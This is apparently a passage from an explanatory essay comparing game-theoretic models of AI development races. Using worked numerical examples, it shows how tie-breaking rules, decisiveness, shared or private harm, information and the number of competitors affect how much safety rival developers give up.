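The forestalling and backfire terms both rest on the assumption that a win stops the other attempt in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that success with AGI would bring such control. Dominance may require a long lead. Rivals may steal the leading system, and a state that expects to be dominated may turn to sabotage or military strikes. These are partly reasons to think that a win is unlikely, but they also suggest that an actor could win and still be unable to shut down a dangerous program elsewhere.

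Suppose, at the other extreme, that both attempts always run their course. A disaster by either player harms both, and the first shot matters only if both attempts would win. Its value is then

e wᵢwⱼ,

which is the contest term alone. If a win stops the rival's attempt only some of the time, the other two terms shrink in proportion.

In the running example, both players now get −0.36825 if they both choose low capability, and a player that switches alone to high gets −0.356 under the first-shot rule. The gain from switching is still positive, but it drops from 0.029 to about 0.012. Both choosing high is still the only equilibrium, in line with the expectation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The level of enmity at which players stop choosing low capability rises slightly, from 0.53 to 0.57.

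For a high player against a low one, the value of the first shot rises from 0.154 to 0.1755, even though the gain from switching falls. The forestalling and backfire terms together had counted against going first, because the high player was more likely to cause a disaster that its rival's win would have prevented than to prevent one itself. The gain from switching falls because a high-capability attempt is now dangerous even when it comes second, since the rival's win no longer stops it.

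The contrast between the rules is sharper if a win can't prevent the rival's disaster. If a coin toss decided the order, a player who switched alone to high capability would get −0.444, well below the −0.36825 from staying with low capability. Low capability would also be better against a high-capability rival, at −0.625 rather than −0.657. Both players would therefore choose low capability, with no second equilibrium, and the risk of disaster in the period would be 0.0975. Under the first-shot rule the risk would be 0.51, and the rule is the whole reason that these two players choose high capability in this case.

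### If a disaster harms only its maker

Some accidents hurt mainly the actor responsible. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cites the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The paper includes a variant of its model for such private risks, in which a player has no reason to prevent its rival's disasters because they don't harm it. According to the paper, its main results on safety improvements and on laggards still hold, because powerful versions are still more dangerous to deploy and losing still hurts. The harm a winner does to the loser is enough to push both players into risks that they would jointly prefer to avoid. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also uses private risk.

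One simple way to put private harm into the running example is to assume that a disaster costs its maker 1, does nothing to the rival and doesn't stop the rival's attempt. A player whose rival has had a disaster then gets 0 unless it has one too. The value of the first shot becomes

e wᵢwⱼ − (1 − e) dᵢwⱼ,

which is the original formula without the forestalling term. For a high player against a low one, it falls from 0.154 to 0.1215.

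That is enough to make both choosing low an equilibrium again, alongside both choosing high. Two low players now get about −0.316 each, and one that switched alone to high would get −0.321 under the first-shot rule. The margin of 0.005 is too thin to show that private harm generally restores restraint, and a slightly worse payoff for the remaining player would reverse it. But the result does show that forestalling can decide the choice, even though it is a small part of the value of the first shot between a high player and a low one. Part of the effect of forestalling doesn't depend on the order, because a stronger attempt is more likely to end the race before the rival has a disaster even when a coin decides who goes first.

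A government could also make whoever causes a shared disaster pay. Tan calculates that this liability must be twice the harm the disaster does to each player for a company to wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Tan accepts that no company or state could pay that much, and proposes that developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

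In the running example, with shared harm and the first-shot rule, a much smaller penalty of about 0.11, roughly a ninth of a player's loss from the disaster, is enough to make mutual low capability an equilibrium. This is because a player who switches to high alone raises their chance of causing a disaster from 0.0375 to 0.30. But a player whose rival has chosen high would still choose high too, so mutual high capability remains an equilibrium. Removing it would take a penalty of about 1.16, which is more than the player's loss from the disaster.

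## Equal capability and the coin toss

When capability levels are equal, a coin toss decides who goes first, so each player's expected payoff is halfway between the payoffs for going first and going second. In the running example, with enmity (e) at 0.6 and two low-capability attempts, a player gets −0.285 if it goes first and −0.42 if it goes second. A player that raises its capability level by the smallest possible amount is certain to go first, which raises its expected payoff by half of the 0.135 difference.

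A version slightly more powerful than the rival's is therefore worth 0.0675 more than an equal one, although its chances of winning, stalling or causing a disaster are almost the same. Between two high-capability attempts, the gain from being slightly more powerful would be larger, about 0.185, but no higher level is available.

### Why equal choices below the maximum don't last

Suppose that players can adjust capability as finely as they like, and that the chances w, d and s change smoothly as they do. Both players choose the same level, somewhere below the maximum, and their attempts have some chance of winning. Let F be a player's payoff from going first at that level. For identical players the value of the first shot is e w(w + d), so each player now expects

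F − ½ e w(w + d).

If one player raises its level by a tiny amount, it goes first for certain. Its attempt becomes slightly more dangerous, but the resulting loss shrinks toward zero as the step gets smaller, so its payoff approaches F. Its gain approaches ½ e w(w + d), which is positive whenever e and w are positive, so a small enough step raises its payoff. Therefore, no equilibrium can have both players attempting at the same level below the maximum.

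Identical players who behave alike can therefore only both choose the maximum capability, both not deploy, or both choose at random. Unequal choices below the maximum could also be an equilibrium, but only if the less capable player would rather move second than slightly exceed its rival's capability.

Suppose capability in the running example can take any value between low and high, with the three chances changing in proportion. A version halfway between then wins with probability 0.55, causes a disaster with probability 0.175 and stalls with probability 0.275. If the rival is less than about 36 percent of the way from low to high, a player does best by choosing slightly more capability than the rival. If the rival is further along, the player does best by choosing high. The only equilibrium is for both to choose high, where neither can exceed the other.

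Both players choosing maximum capability would stop being an equilibrium only if a player preferred going second with a weaker version to tossing a coin for the first shot with the strongest one. In the example, the chance of disaster at high capability would have to exceed about 0.84, with the chance of a stall still at 0.05. No capability level would then be an equilibrium if both players chose it, so two players using the same strategy would have to randomize. *Safety Not Guaranteed* rules out versions that dangerous.

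### What coarse levels protect

The proof requires a step up in capability small enough that its extra risk reduces the player's payoff by less than half the value of moving first. If the next level up is much more dangerous, there may be no such step. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a player at knowledge level 2 can move up from capability level 1 only to level 2. When enmity is 0.3 and a player's most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the paper finds an equilibrium in which two players at knowledge level 2 both choose capability level 1.

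The paper considers only equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy and neither randomizes. In such an equilibrium, players may choose a moderate level of capability if the available levels are coarse. If capability were finely adjustable, players with equal knowledge could choose only the minimum or their maximum.

Adding a single option can stop mutual low capability from being an equilibrium. Suppose e is 0.5 in the running example and the continuation value is −0.25, half the cost of losing. With only low and high available, mutual low capability is an equilibrium, because each player gets about −0.306 and would get −0.320 by switching alone to high. If the halfway version is also available, a player that switches to it alone goes first and gets −0.285, so mutual low capability is no longer an equilibrium. Both choosing the halfway version isn't an equilibrium either, because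 each player would get about −0.417 and could get −0.326 by switching to high.

The only equilibrium left is for both players to choose high, which gives each about −0.486. Adding the halfway version removes the safer equilibrium even though neither player ends up using that version, and the risk of disaster in the period rises from 0.075 to 0.315. The players could have ended up at high with only two versions available, because both choosing high was already an equilibrium.

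The moderate equilibria in the 2022 model depend partly on how many versions the players can choose from. A state choosing between two very different weapons may fit the coarse model reasonably well. A developer that can make its system slightly more powerful by running it on a few more computers seems to fit the fine model better.

### The all-pay auction

Economists have studied almost the same jump in the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays its bid. They use it to model lobbying, political campaigns and research races, where the losers don't get their effort back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) work out its equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, assuming that all bidders know what the prize is worth to each of them and that a random draw breaks ties.

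When two bidders both value the prize at 1, no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If they make the same bid below 1, either could raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty by bidding slightly more. If they both bid 1, each loses 0.5 on average and would do better to bid nothing. If their bids differ, the higher bidder could bid less and still win.

Now suppose one bidder draws its bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. A rival that bids x wins with probability x and pays x, so its expected profit is

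x − x = 0,

whatever x it picks. It might as well draw its own bid in the same way, and then both are making best responses. Baye and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium for two equal bidders. Each bids one half on average, so the two bids together use up the whole value of the prize. Exact ties have probability zero.

Because the players in the example's technology race have a maximum capability level, they don't end up choosing at random. Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* adds a maximum bid to the all-pay auction. When two bidders value the prize at 1, both bid the cap if it is below one half, because an even chance of winning is worth more than the bid. If the cap is between one half and 1, they sometimes bid the cap and sometimes choose a lower bid at random. With a cap of 0.75, for instance, by the paper's formulas each bidder bids 0.75 half the time and otherwise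 chooses at random between 0 and 0.5. They never bid between 0.5 and 0.75, because going up to the cap would give them a chance of tying with a rival who bids it.

A cap can therefore keep both players at the same capability, at almost any level, by ruling out everything above it. In the running example, if an enforced cap were set at low capability, both players would choose low and get −0.3525 each, compared with −0.5205 without the cap.

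Che and Gale's main result is that such a ceiling can raise total spending when the bidders are unequal, because it stops the stronger bidder from outbidding the weaker one and so encourages the weaker one to bid more. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, a ceiling at capability level 1 would likewise raise the chance that a laggard that deploys wins the period, from 0.01 to 0.15, but the chance of a disaster would still fall, from 0.315 to 0.2625.

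### Where the likeness fails

When a player chooses high capability, much of the expected harm falls on its rival, since a disaster harms both, whereas only the bidder pays for a bid in an auction. The general theory of all-pay contests omits this harm to the rival. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) allows bidders with very different costs and abilities, and finds that identical contestants always earn zero. But in that framework a rival's bid affects a player only by deciding who wins, while the loser of a technology race is also affected by how dangerous the winner's attempt was.

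An auction bidder can also bid nothing and lose nothing, so competition can't push its expected profit below zero. A player facing a shared risk can't avoid it by staying out. In the running example, a player that doesn't deploy against a high-capability rival gets −0.705, worse than the −0.5205 it gets by deploying.

The first-shot rule isn't quite "all-pay", because the second attempt takes effect only after a stall. Between two high-capability players that happens 5 percent of the time, so a player that loses the coin toss loses very little extra by having chosen high capability. Outbidding the rival therefore takes less sacrifice than in an all-pay auction, which helps explain why players in the example choose maximum capability so readily.

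### Can a different rule for equal levels help?

A modeler may choose a coin toss only because the model must specify what happens when two choices are equal. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, argue that when a game's payoffs jump, the rule for dividing them at the jump should be part of the solution rather than the model's description. They prove that there is always a rule under which the game has an equilibrium, if players may randomize.

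Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, retell their example of two psychologists on a four-mile highway. One must set up in California, on the first three miles, and the other in Oregon, on the last mile. Clients go to whoever is nearer, so both psychologists want to be close to the state line. If both are on the line and split the clients equally, the Californian gets two miles' worth, but could get almost three by stepping back slightly. A smaller step back is always better, so the Californian has no best location. If the rule at the line instead gives each psychologist the clients in their own state, neither gains by moving away.

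Under the first-shot rule, no way of breaking a tie between identical players removes the incentive to edge ahead for both of them. Suppose that at equal levels player i goes first with probability p. By edging ahead, i would gain 1 − p times the value of the first shot, and j would gain p times that value. The two gains add up to the full value, so at least one player wants to edge ahead, whatever p is. Siegel uses a similar argument to show that contests have an equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule, and Haimanko (2023), in *Bayesian Nash equilibrium in all-pay auctions with interdependent types*, finds that the tie-breaking rule doesn't change the set of equilibria even when bidders have private information.

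The tie-breaking rule matters again when players can't slightly outbid each other. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that the rule is decisive in auctions with a binding cap, because both bidders then sometimes bid exactly the cap. Total bids are highest when a suitable cap is combined with a tie-break that slightly favors the weaker bidder. Always favoring the stronger bidder lowers total bids, because the weaker bidder stays out more often. The experiment in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) found that favorable tie-breaks and caps made weaker contestants less discouraged.

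Suppose two players are identical except that one, the incumbent, shoots first whenever their capability levels are equal. The incumbent then gains nothing by edging ahead from a tie, while the challenger gains the full value of the first shot, instead of the half it would gain if a coin toss decided ties.

With only low and high capability available and e at 0.6, even both actors choosing high is not stable under this rule. A challenger can't go first against a high-capability incumbent, so it slightly prefers low (−0.700) to high (−0.706). If the challenger chooses low, the incumbent prefers low too, since it would still go first. But the challenger would then switch to high, and the incumbent would return to high in response. In the only equilibrium, both randomize, with the incumbent choosing high about 94 percent of the time and the challenger choosing low about 90 percent of the time.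 The risk of disaster in the period is about 0.29, only a little below the 0.315 under a coin toss.

One way to break a tie in capability is to let the player with the safer design go first. Weightlifting long used a similar tiebreaker, ranking the lighter athlete first when two lifted the same weight. In a technology race, the safer player would then gain nothing by edging ahead of an equally capable rival, while the more dangerous player would gain the full value it places on moving first. Equally safe designs would still need another tiebreaker.

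The rule helps most when a leader faces a laggard that is already at its limit. Suppose both choose capability level 1, as in the earlier example. The first shot is worth 0.185 to the leader, so under a coin toss the leader would gain 0.0925 by securing it. With coarse levels, it can secure the first shot only by choosing high capability, and it prefers high to low however bad the continuation value is. If the safer design goes first, the leader already has the first shot at level 1 and prefers to stay there as long as its continuation value is better than about −0.27. The laggard can't overtake it. Bich and Laraki mention a close parallel in price competition, where two firms with different costs can settle on definite prices if customers who face equal prices buy from the firm with lower costs.

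Players with equal knowledge can easily evade the rule if they can make fine adjustments to their capability. A player could spend heavily on making its design safer and still lose the first move to a rival with a slightly more powerful version. Safety would be reliably rewarded only at maximum capability, where no player can add more power.

**Nobody wins.** Equally capable players might instead block each other's attempts. If this prevents disasters as well as victories, each player gets the continuation value, which is −0.3 in the example. If it prevents only victories, both players still risk a disaster. The table shows how much a player would gain by edging ahead of an identical rival under each rule, with e at 0.6.

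| Rule at equal levels | Both low | Both halfway to high |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin toss** | 0.068 each | 0.120 each |
| **Incumbent goes first** | Incumbent 0, challenger 0.135 | Incumbent 0, challenger 0.239 |
| **No win and no disaster** | 0.015 each | −0.037 each |
| **No win, but disasters possible** | 0.083 each | 0.187 each |

When equal attempts cancel out completely, the jump in payoff from edging ahead is small at low capability and negative at the halfway level. Two players at the halfway level would rather stay deadlocked than go first with such a dangerous capability, so equal choices below the maximum can last. This is consistent with the argument about dividing the first shot, because here neither player gets it. But if deadlocked attempts can still cause disasters, the incentive to edge ahead is larger than under a coin toss.

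The jump in a player's chance of moving first can also occur away from equal capability. In *All-Pay Auctions with Ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson, 2016), a bidder wins only by outbidding its rival by more than a set margin, and otherwise they tie. With a similar margin in a technology race, a coin toss would decide who moves first unless one player's lead exceeded the margin. A smaller lead would gain nothing, so a player that wanted to be sure of moving first would have to accept the extra danger of a larger increase in capability. With e at 0.5, mutual low capability would again be an equilibrium if the margin were more than about 80 percent of the distance from low to high. A margin of half that distance would be too small, since a player could gain by going just past it.

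## Races in which a lead only improves the odds

Under the first-shot rule, the player with even the smallest lead in capability goes first but may not win, because the first attempt may stall or cause a disaster. In some other models of risky races, the smallest lead wins the race outright, while in others it only improves a player's odds of winning. The models also differ on whether a losing player can do any harm.

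### When the top score always wins

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score (skill minus safety) finishes first, and only its AI can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call skill "capability", but it is fixed for each team, unlike the capability level that a player chooses under the first-shot rule.

The equilibrium described earlier for this model assumed that no team knows anyone's skill. Now suppose there are two teams that know both skills, and that the leader's skill is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. On the paper's scale, where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the laggard, because its AI would work with about that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity, so the laggard has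 no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, without tempting the laggard to overtake it. It chooses that level because a lower one would add risk and gain nothing. If its lead is at least as large as e, it chooses complete safety. A leader with a lead of 0.4 takes a 60 percent risk of disaster if e is 1, but only a 33 percent risk if e is 0.6.

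In this equilibrium, the laggard's safety level is Δ lower than the leader's, so their scores are equal, and the equilibrium holds only if the leader wins ties. If a coin flip decided ties, the leader would want to raise its score slightly, for the same reason that equal capability levels don't last under the first-shot rule.

### What each team knows

Suppose instead that each team knows its own skill but not its rival's. Let e be 1, and let each skill be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the rival always sets its safety at half its skill, its score is also half its skill, and so is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with skill x and safety s then has the higher score with probability x − s, and its AI works with probability s. Since losing is worth nothing to it when e is 1, the team chooses s to maximize

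s(x − s),

which is largest when s is half of x. Setting safety at half of skill is therefore a best response to a rival that does the same. The more skilled team always wins, and the higher of the two skills averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one third.

When both teams know both skills, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A quarter of the time the lead is more than 1 and the race is perfectly safe. The rest of the time the risk averages about 56 percent, so the overall risk is 41.7 percent. When neither team knows any skill, the earlier formula μ/(en) gives a safety level of 1, which means no risk, though there would be some risk if the range of skills were any narrower.

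The next table compares this example with two others, using the paper's formulas for two teams.

| | e = 1, skills from 0 to 2 | e = 1, skills from 0 to 10 | e = 0.5, skills from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any skill** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Each knows its own** | 33.3% | 1.3% | 55.6% |
| **Each knows both** | 41.7% | 9.7% | 41.7% |

With private knowledge, only teams with low skill take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams have low skill. With public knowledge, two highly skilled teams also take large risks if their skills are close. As the range of skills widens, the chance that both teams' skills are low shrinks faster than the chance that they are close, which is why the gap between 1.3 and 9.7 percent is so large.

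Public knowledge is safer in the last column because enmity is low, so a lead of only 0.5 is enough for total safety. But a team can take advantage of its lead only if it knows about it.

Complete ignorance is always safest, because no team learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on knowledge, because states probably have at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

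### Decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but let the weaker side win sometimes. If two states have performances kᵢ and kⱼ, where performance is skill minus safety, state i wins with probability

exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)).

This is a logistic function in which m, the race's decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the original model. According to the paper, decisiveness is likely to be low when developers must search widely for an approach that works, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

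The effect on safety is easiest to see when two states have equal skill and know it. Suppose both choose safety level s, and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is mεse/4. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. The two balance at

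s = 2/(me),

or at total safety if this is more than 1. Doubling decisiveness halves the safety of two evenly matched rivals, once they have started taking risks at all. When races are only slightly decisive, both choose total safety, because giving up safety does too little for their chances of winning.

The following results apply the paper's equations to the example with e = 1 and skills from 0 to 2, when both states know both skills. The last row is the original model. These figures are an illustration, and the paper does not report them.

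| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety when skills are equal | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 55% | 1 | 6% |
| **5** | 62% | 0.4 | 37% |
| **10** | 73% | 0.2 | 46% |
| **No limit** | 100% | 0 | 42% |

In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which skills are public knowledge, the risk rises steeply with decisiveness, m, and then falls slightly. When m is 10, a leader with a skill lead of about 0.51 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins 80 percent of the time. The laggard, with a safety level of only 0.125, wins the other 20 percent. Without luck, the leader would be about as careful and would always win, so the reckless laggard would never deploy. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that more decisiveness never lowers the risk when states know only their own skill or nobody's. For public knowledge, they prove only that the risk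 is higher in the limit of extreme decisiveness than when m is close to zero.

Decisiveness has a similar effect on whether rivals can agree to stop, since a mutual pause can hold at higher levels of hostility when the race is less decisive. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and improves performance by 0.15. The paper uses the same logistic function, with a parameter σ that equals 1/m. If the countries have equal skill and the winner takes everything, its formulas imply that a mutual pause is an equilibrium when hostility, e, is below about 0.39 for m = 10, or below about 0.57 for the less decisive race with m = 5.

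In the paper's formula, one of the countries always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which country will win. The paper instead describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is possible.

### When it helps to know a rival's skill

Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's skills. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with e at 0.9 and skills from 0 to 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. Ignorance of all skills, including one's own, is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

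When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little to gain by cutting safety. But states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to get ahead. This second effect depends on a small cut in safety making a large difference to the result, so it weakens quickly as luck becomes more important. The formula shows that, for two equal states, safety doubles whenever m halves.

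Adding luck to the race affects safety much less when each state knows only its own skill. Such a state already faces a wide range of possible opponents, and performing slightly better would put it ahead of only a few of them. More randomness barely changes that calculation, so safety improves more slowly as m falls, and the race becomes more dangerous than one in which states also know their rivals' skills.

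The disadvantage of public knowledge can also disappear at the other extreme, where luck plays no part. With e at 0.9 and skills from 0 to 1.44, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent under both private and public knowledge. In this simulation, public knowledge is clearly worse only in races that are quite decisive but where luck still matters.

In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results while still investing heavily in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts for close rivals. They explain this by the uncertainty of technological progress, which makes sacrificing safety for speed unlikely to be worth the risk, even for rivals that know they are close. This explanation is reasonable, but laboratories would behave the same way if enmity between them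 were low, or if they believed disaster was unlikely however fast they moved. The researchers also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Their advice on openness therefore depends on the stage of the technology. Revealing skills seems to help in the early, uncertain stages, when it can prevent a state from racing because it wrongly believes it is behind. It can do harm in the final stages, when everyone knows what remains to be done. These results assume that states choose once. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain when firms can respond to each other over time.

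### If the loser's safety also counts

Under the first-shot rule, the player that goes second can cause a disaster if the first attempt stalls. This cannot happen in the models above because only the winner can deploy. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels, with a weight γ between one half and 1 on the winner's. The loser's safety could matter because, for example, it might run dangerous tests of its own before the race ends.

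Suppose again that two states with e at 1 and skills from 0 to 2 are in a race without luck, and neither knows its own or its rival's skill. If only the winner's safety counts, both choose total safety. If both safety levels count equally, cutting safety adds only half as much danger to a state's own victory but improves its performance just as much. Each state therefore cuts its safety to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 50 percent.

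In general, safety in this example equals γ. Each state suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness and so takes less care, just as a country pollutes more when much of the smoke drifts across the border. The paper calls this a public-good effect.

A second effect partly offsets the first when e is below 1. A state with low skill will probably lose, but it now has a reason to be careful because its safety level affects what happens after its defeat. States with fairly high skill, however, become the most reckless, and they are more likely to win. On balance, the risk rises as the loser's share grows in all three cases of knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers should then focus less on the weakest actors and more on the strong ones, for instance by encouraging them to share safety knowledge.

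Averaging the loser's safety level with the winner's produces less risk than letting both states deploy independently. Two states with a safety level of 0.5 produce a 50 percent risk under the average, the same as a single winner at that level, whereas two independent deployments, each with a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, would produce a 75 percent risk. When neither state knows its own or its rival's skill, both choose the same safety level, so all of the added danger comes from the change in incentives. When states know their skills, the loser is usually less skilled and less careful, so giving its safety level more weight also raises the risk directly.

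Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider rivals that disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and suggest that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do. The state that minds less takes fewer safety precautions, and its rival responds by cutting back on its own.

### The least restrained player

One reckless player has even more influence if its choice alone determines the danger to everybody. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe, so the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest choice. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for a prize, and a player that chose looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α. The exponent α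 measures how strongly the contest favors the stronger side, much as decisiveness does.

In any equilibrium in which players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of restriction. A player stricter than the loosest one could relax its restrictions to match. That would improve its odds of winning without adding danger, because the loosest player has already set the risk for everyone. Even a player that cares little about winning would therefore relax its restrictions.

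A common level is stable only if no player wants to exceed it, and the player that most wants the prize would be the first to do so. The equilibrium levels therefore depend only on that player's preferences, and replacing all the others with more cautious players would not change them.

Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because no player can reduce the danger by being stricter alone. Like *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Polborn therefore concentrates on the safest equilibrium. Even in that equilibrium, everyone chooses the loosest possible restrictions if α is large enough, however little they value the prize compared with survival.

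The threshold makes this model different from the first-shot rule, under which a low-capability player that matches a high-capability rival adds at least a little danger of its own. The model is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where firms also advance toward an unknown threshold and only the leading firm's technology matters, although each firm there can see whether the other has stopped. Both models fit dangers that depend on a fact of nature, such as whether a certain kind of explosion can ignite the atmosphere. They fit dangers that come from mistakes less well, because each additional careless developer adds another chance for a mistake.

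### Two rivals or many

In Polborn's model, two rivals can be worse than many. The paper's example supposes that the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the loosest level. Losing is worth 0, a catastrophe −1 and winning π. If R is the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium with N players, then

R/(1 − R) = (N − 1)απ/(N² + Nπ),

as long as the loosest possible choice is at least that dangerous. With π at 0.1, winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe while losing, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09. The formula then gives these risks.

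| Number of players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| **3** | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| **5** | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| **10** | 2.6% | 21.1% |

The risk falls as the number of players grows because a small increase in strength improves a player's odds less when it has many opponents, while a catastrophe harms the player about as much as it would with only one.

More rivals also reduce each player's chance of enjoying the prize, which makes survival slightly less valuable and has the opposite effect. Polborn shows that this can't reverse the result if π is at most 1, and considers that a mild condition because almost anyone would refuse an even bet between a prize and the end of the world. On the enmity scale, however, this condition requires e to be at most 0.5. With e at 0.6, as in the running example, and α at 3, the risk changes little, rising from 39 percent with two players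 to 40 percent with three and falling to 38 percent with four.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes the risk much higher. With e at 1 and skills from 0 to 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent when no team knows any skill, from 33 to 67 percent when each knows only its own, and from 42 to 67 percent when each knows every team's skill. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skills vary widely, because additional teams then make it less likely that the winner has low skill.

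The two models differ mainly in when a player's carelessness harms it. In the older model, a team's low safety level matters only if that team wins. With five teams and no knowledge of skills, each team wins a fifth of the time, so its own corner-cutting usually does it no harm. In Polborn's model, a player that passes the threshold causes a catastrophe whether or not it would have won, so having more rivals doesn't reduce the harm it can expect from its own recklessness.

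A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Polborn again finds that more competitors increase the danger. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) announced it in June as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly says that a fixed pool of industry resources shifts toward speed.

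In the newer model, firms may also keep racing when the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if the others caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. The same is true in the running example when the rival has chosen high capability.

These models disagree, so none of them supports a general rule about the best number of competitors. A government that wanted to merge laboratories for safety would first need to know whether a careless laboratory endangers the world only if it finishes first.

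### A first shot that is likely but not certain

The first-shot rule can also include luck, so that the more capable attempt usually, but not always, takes effect first. In the running example, with e at 0.6, suppose one player chooses low capability and the other chooses high. Let q be the probability that the high-capability attempt takes effect first. Then q is one half under the random-order rule and 1 under the first-shot rule.

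When both players have chosen low capability, each expects −0.3525. A player that switches alone to high gets −0.3235 if it goes first and −0.4775 if it goes second. It gains by switching only if

−0.3235q − 0.4775(1 − q) > −0.3525,

which requires q to be more than about 0.81. If the weaker attempt goes first at least a fifth of the time, mutual low capability therefore survives as an equilibrium. The first-shot rule's effect on these players depends on the order being fairly reliable, but it needn't be certain.

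With the logistic function, q passes 0.81 when decisiveness, m, is about 1.46, if low and high capability are one unit apart. Letting players choose any level between low and high lowers this threshold only to about 1.4. Under the strict rule, mutual low capability never holds when players can choose intermediate levels. When the order depends partly on luck, though, a tiny lead improves the odds only slightly, and the extra danger can outweigh that improvement.

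The strict rule is therefore most convincing where the stronger system reliably acts first, as when one side's software can disable the other's within minutes. It is less convincing where secrecy, distance or bad luck often lets the weaker side act first.

The following table compares the rules. Its last column describes a very small lead in capability, performance or looseness, according to the model.

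| Model | Who can win | Who can do harm | Whether a win prevents the rival's harm | What a small lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-shot rule (*Safety Not Guaranteed*)** | Either player, but the second only after a stall | Either player, but the second only after a stall | Yes, if the win comes first | A certain first shot, which raises the chance of winning from 0.34 to 0.45 between two low-capability players in the running example |
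| **Armstrong and colleagues** | Only the team with the top score | Only the winner | Yes, because losers never deploy | The whole race |
| **Emery-Xu and colleagues, basic model** | Either state, with better odds for the better performer | Only the winner | Yes, because the loser never deploys | Slightly better odds, improving faster when decisiveness is high |
| **Emery-Xu and colleagues, with the loser's safety included** | Either state, with better odds for the better performer | Both states | No | Slightly better odds, improving faster when decisiveness is high |
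| **Polborn** | Any player, with better odds for the less restrained | The least restrained player, on behalf of all | No, because any catastrophe comes before the contest for the prize | Slightly better odds, improving faster when α is high |

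## Leaders and laggards over many periods

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Polborn, each player chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, players choose again after every period that ends without a result, and they may learn something between periods. A player that dislikes its present options can wait for safer ones, but a player that is behind can expect to gain less by waiting, because its rival will probably finish learning first.

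Players in this model learn automatically, without investing, so a player that does not deploy is as likely to move up a level as one whose attempt has just stalled. If nobody ever wins or causes a disaster, each player's payoff is only slightly better than the payoff from losing.

Players have a reason to wait until they reach knowledge level 3, where attempts are perfectly safe. A player that reaches it alone gets 0 and its rival gets −e, where e is enmity. If both reach it in the same period, each expects −e/2.

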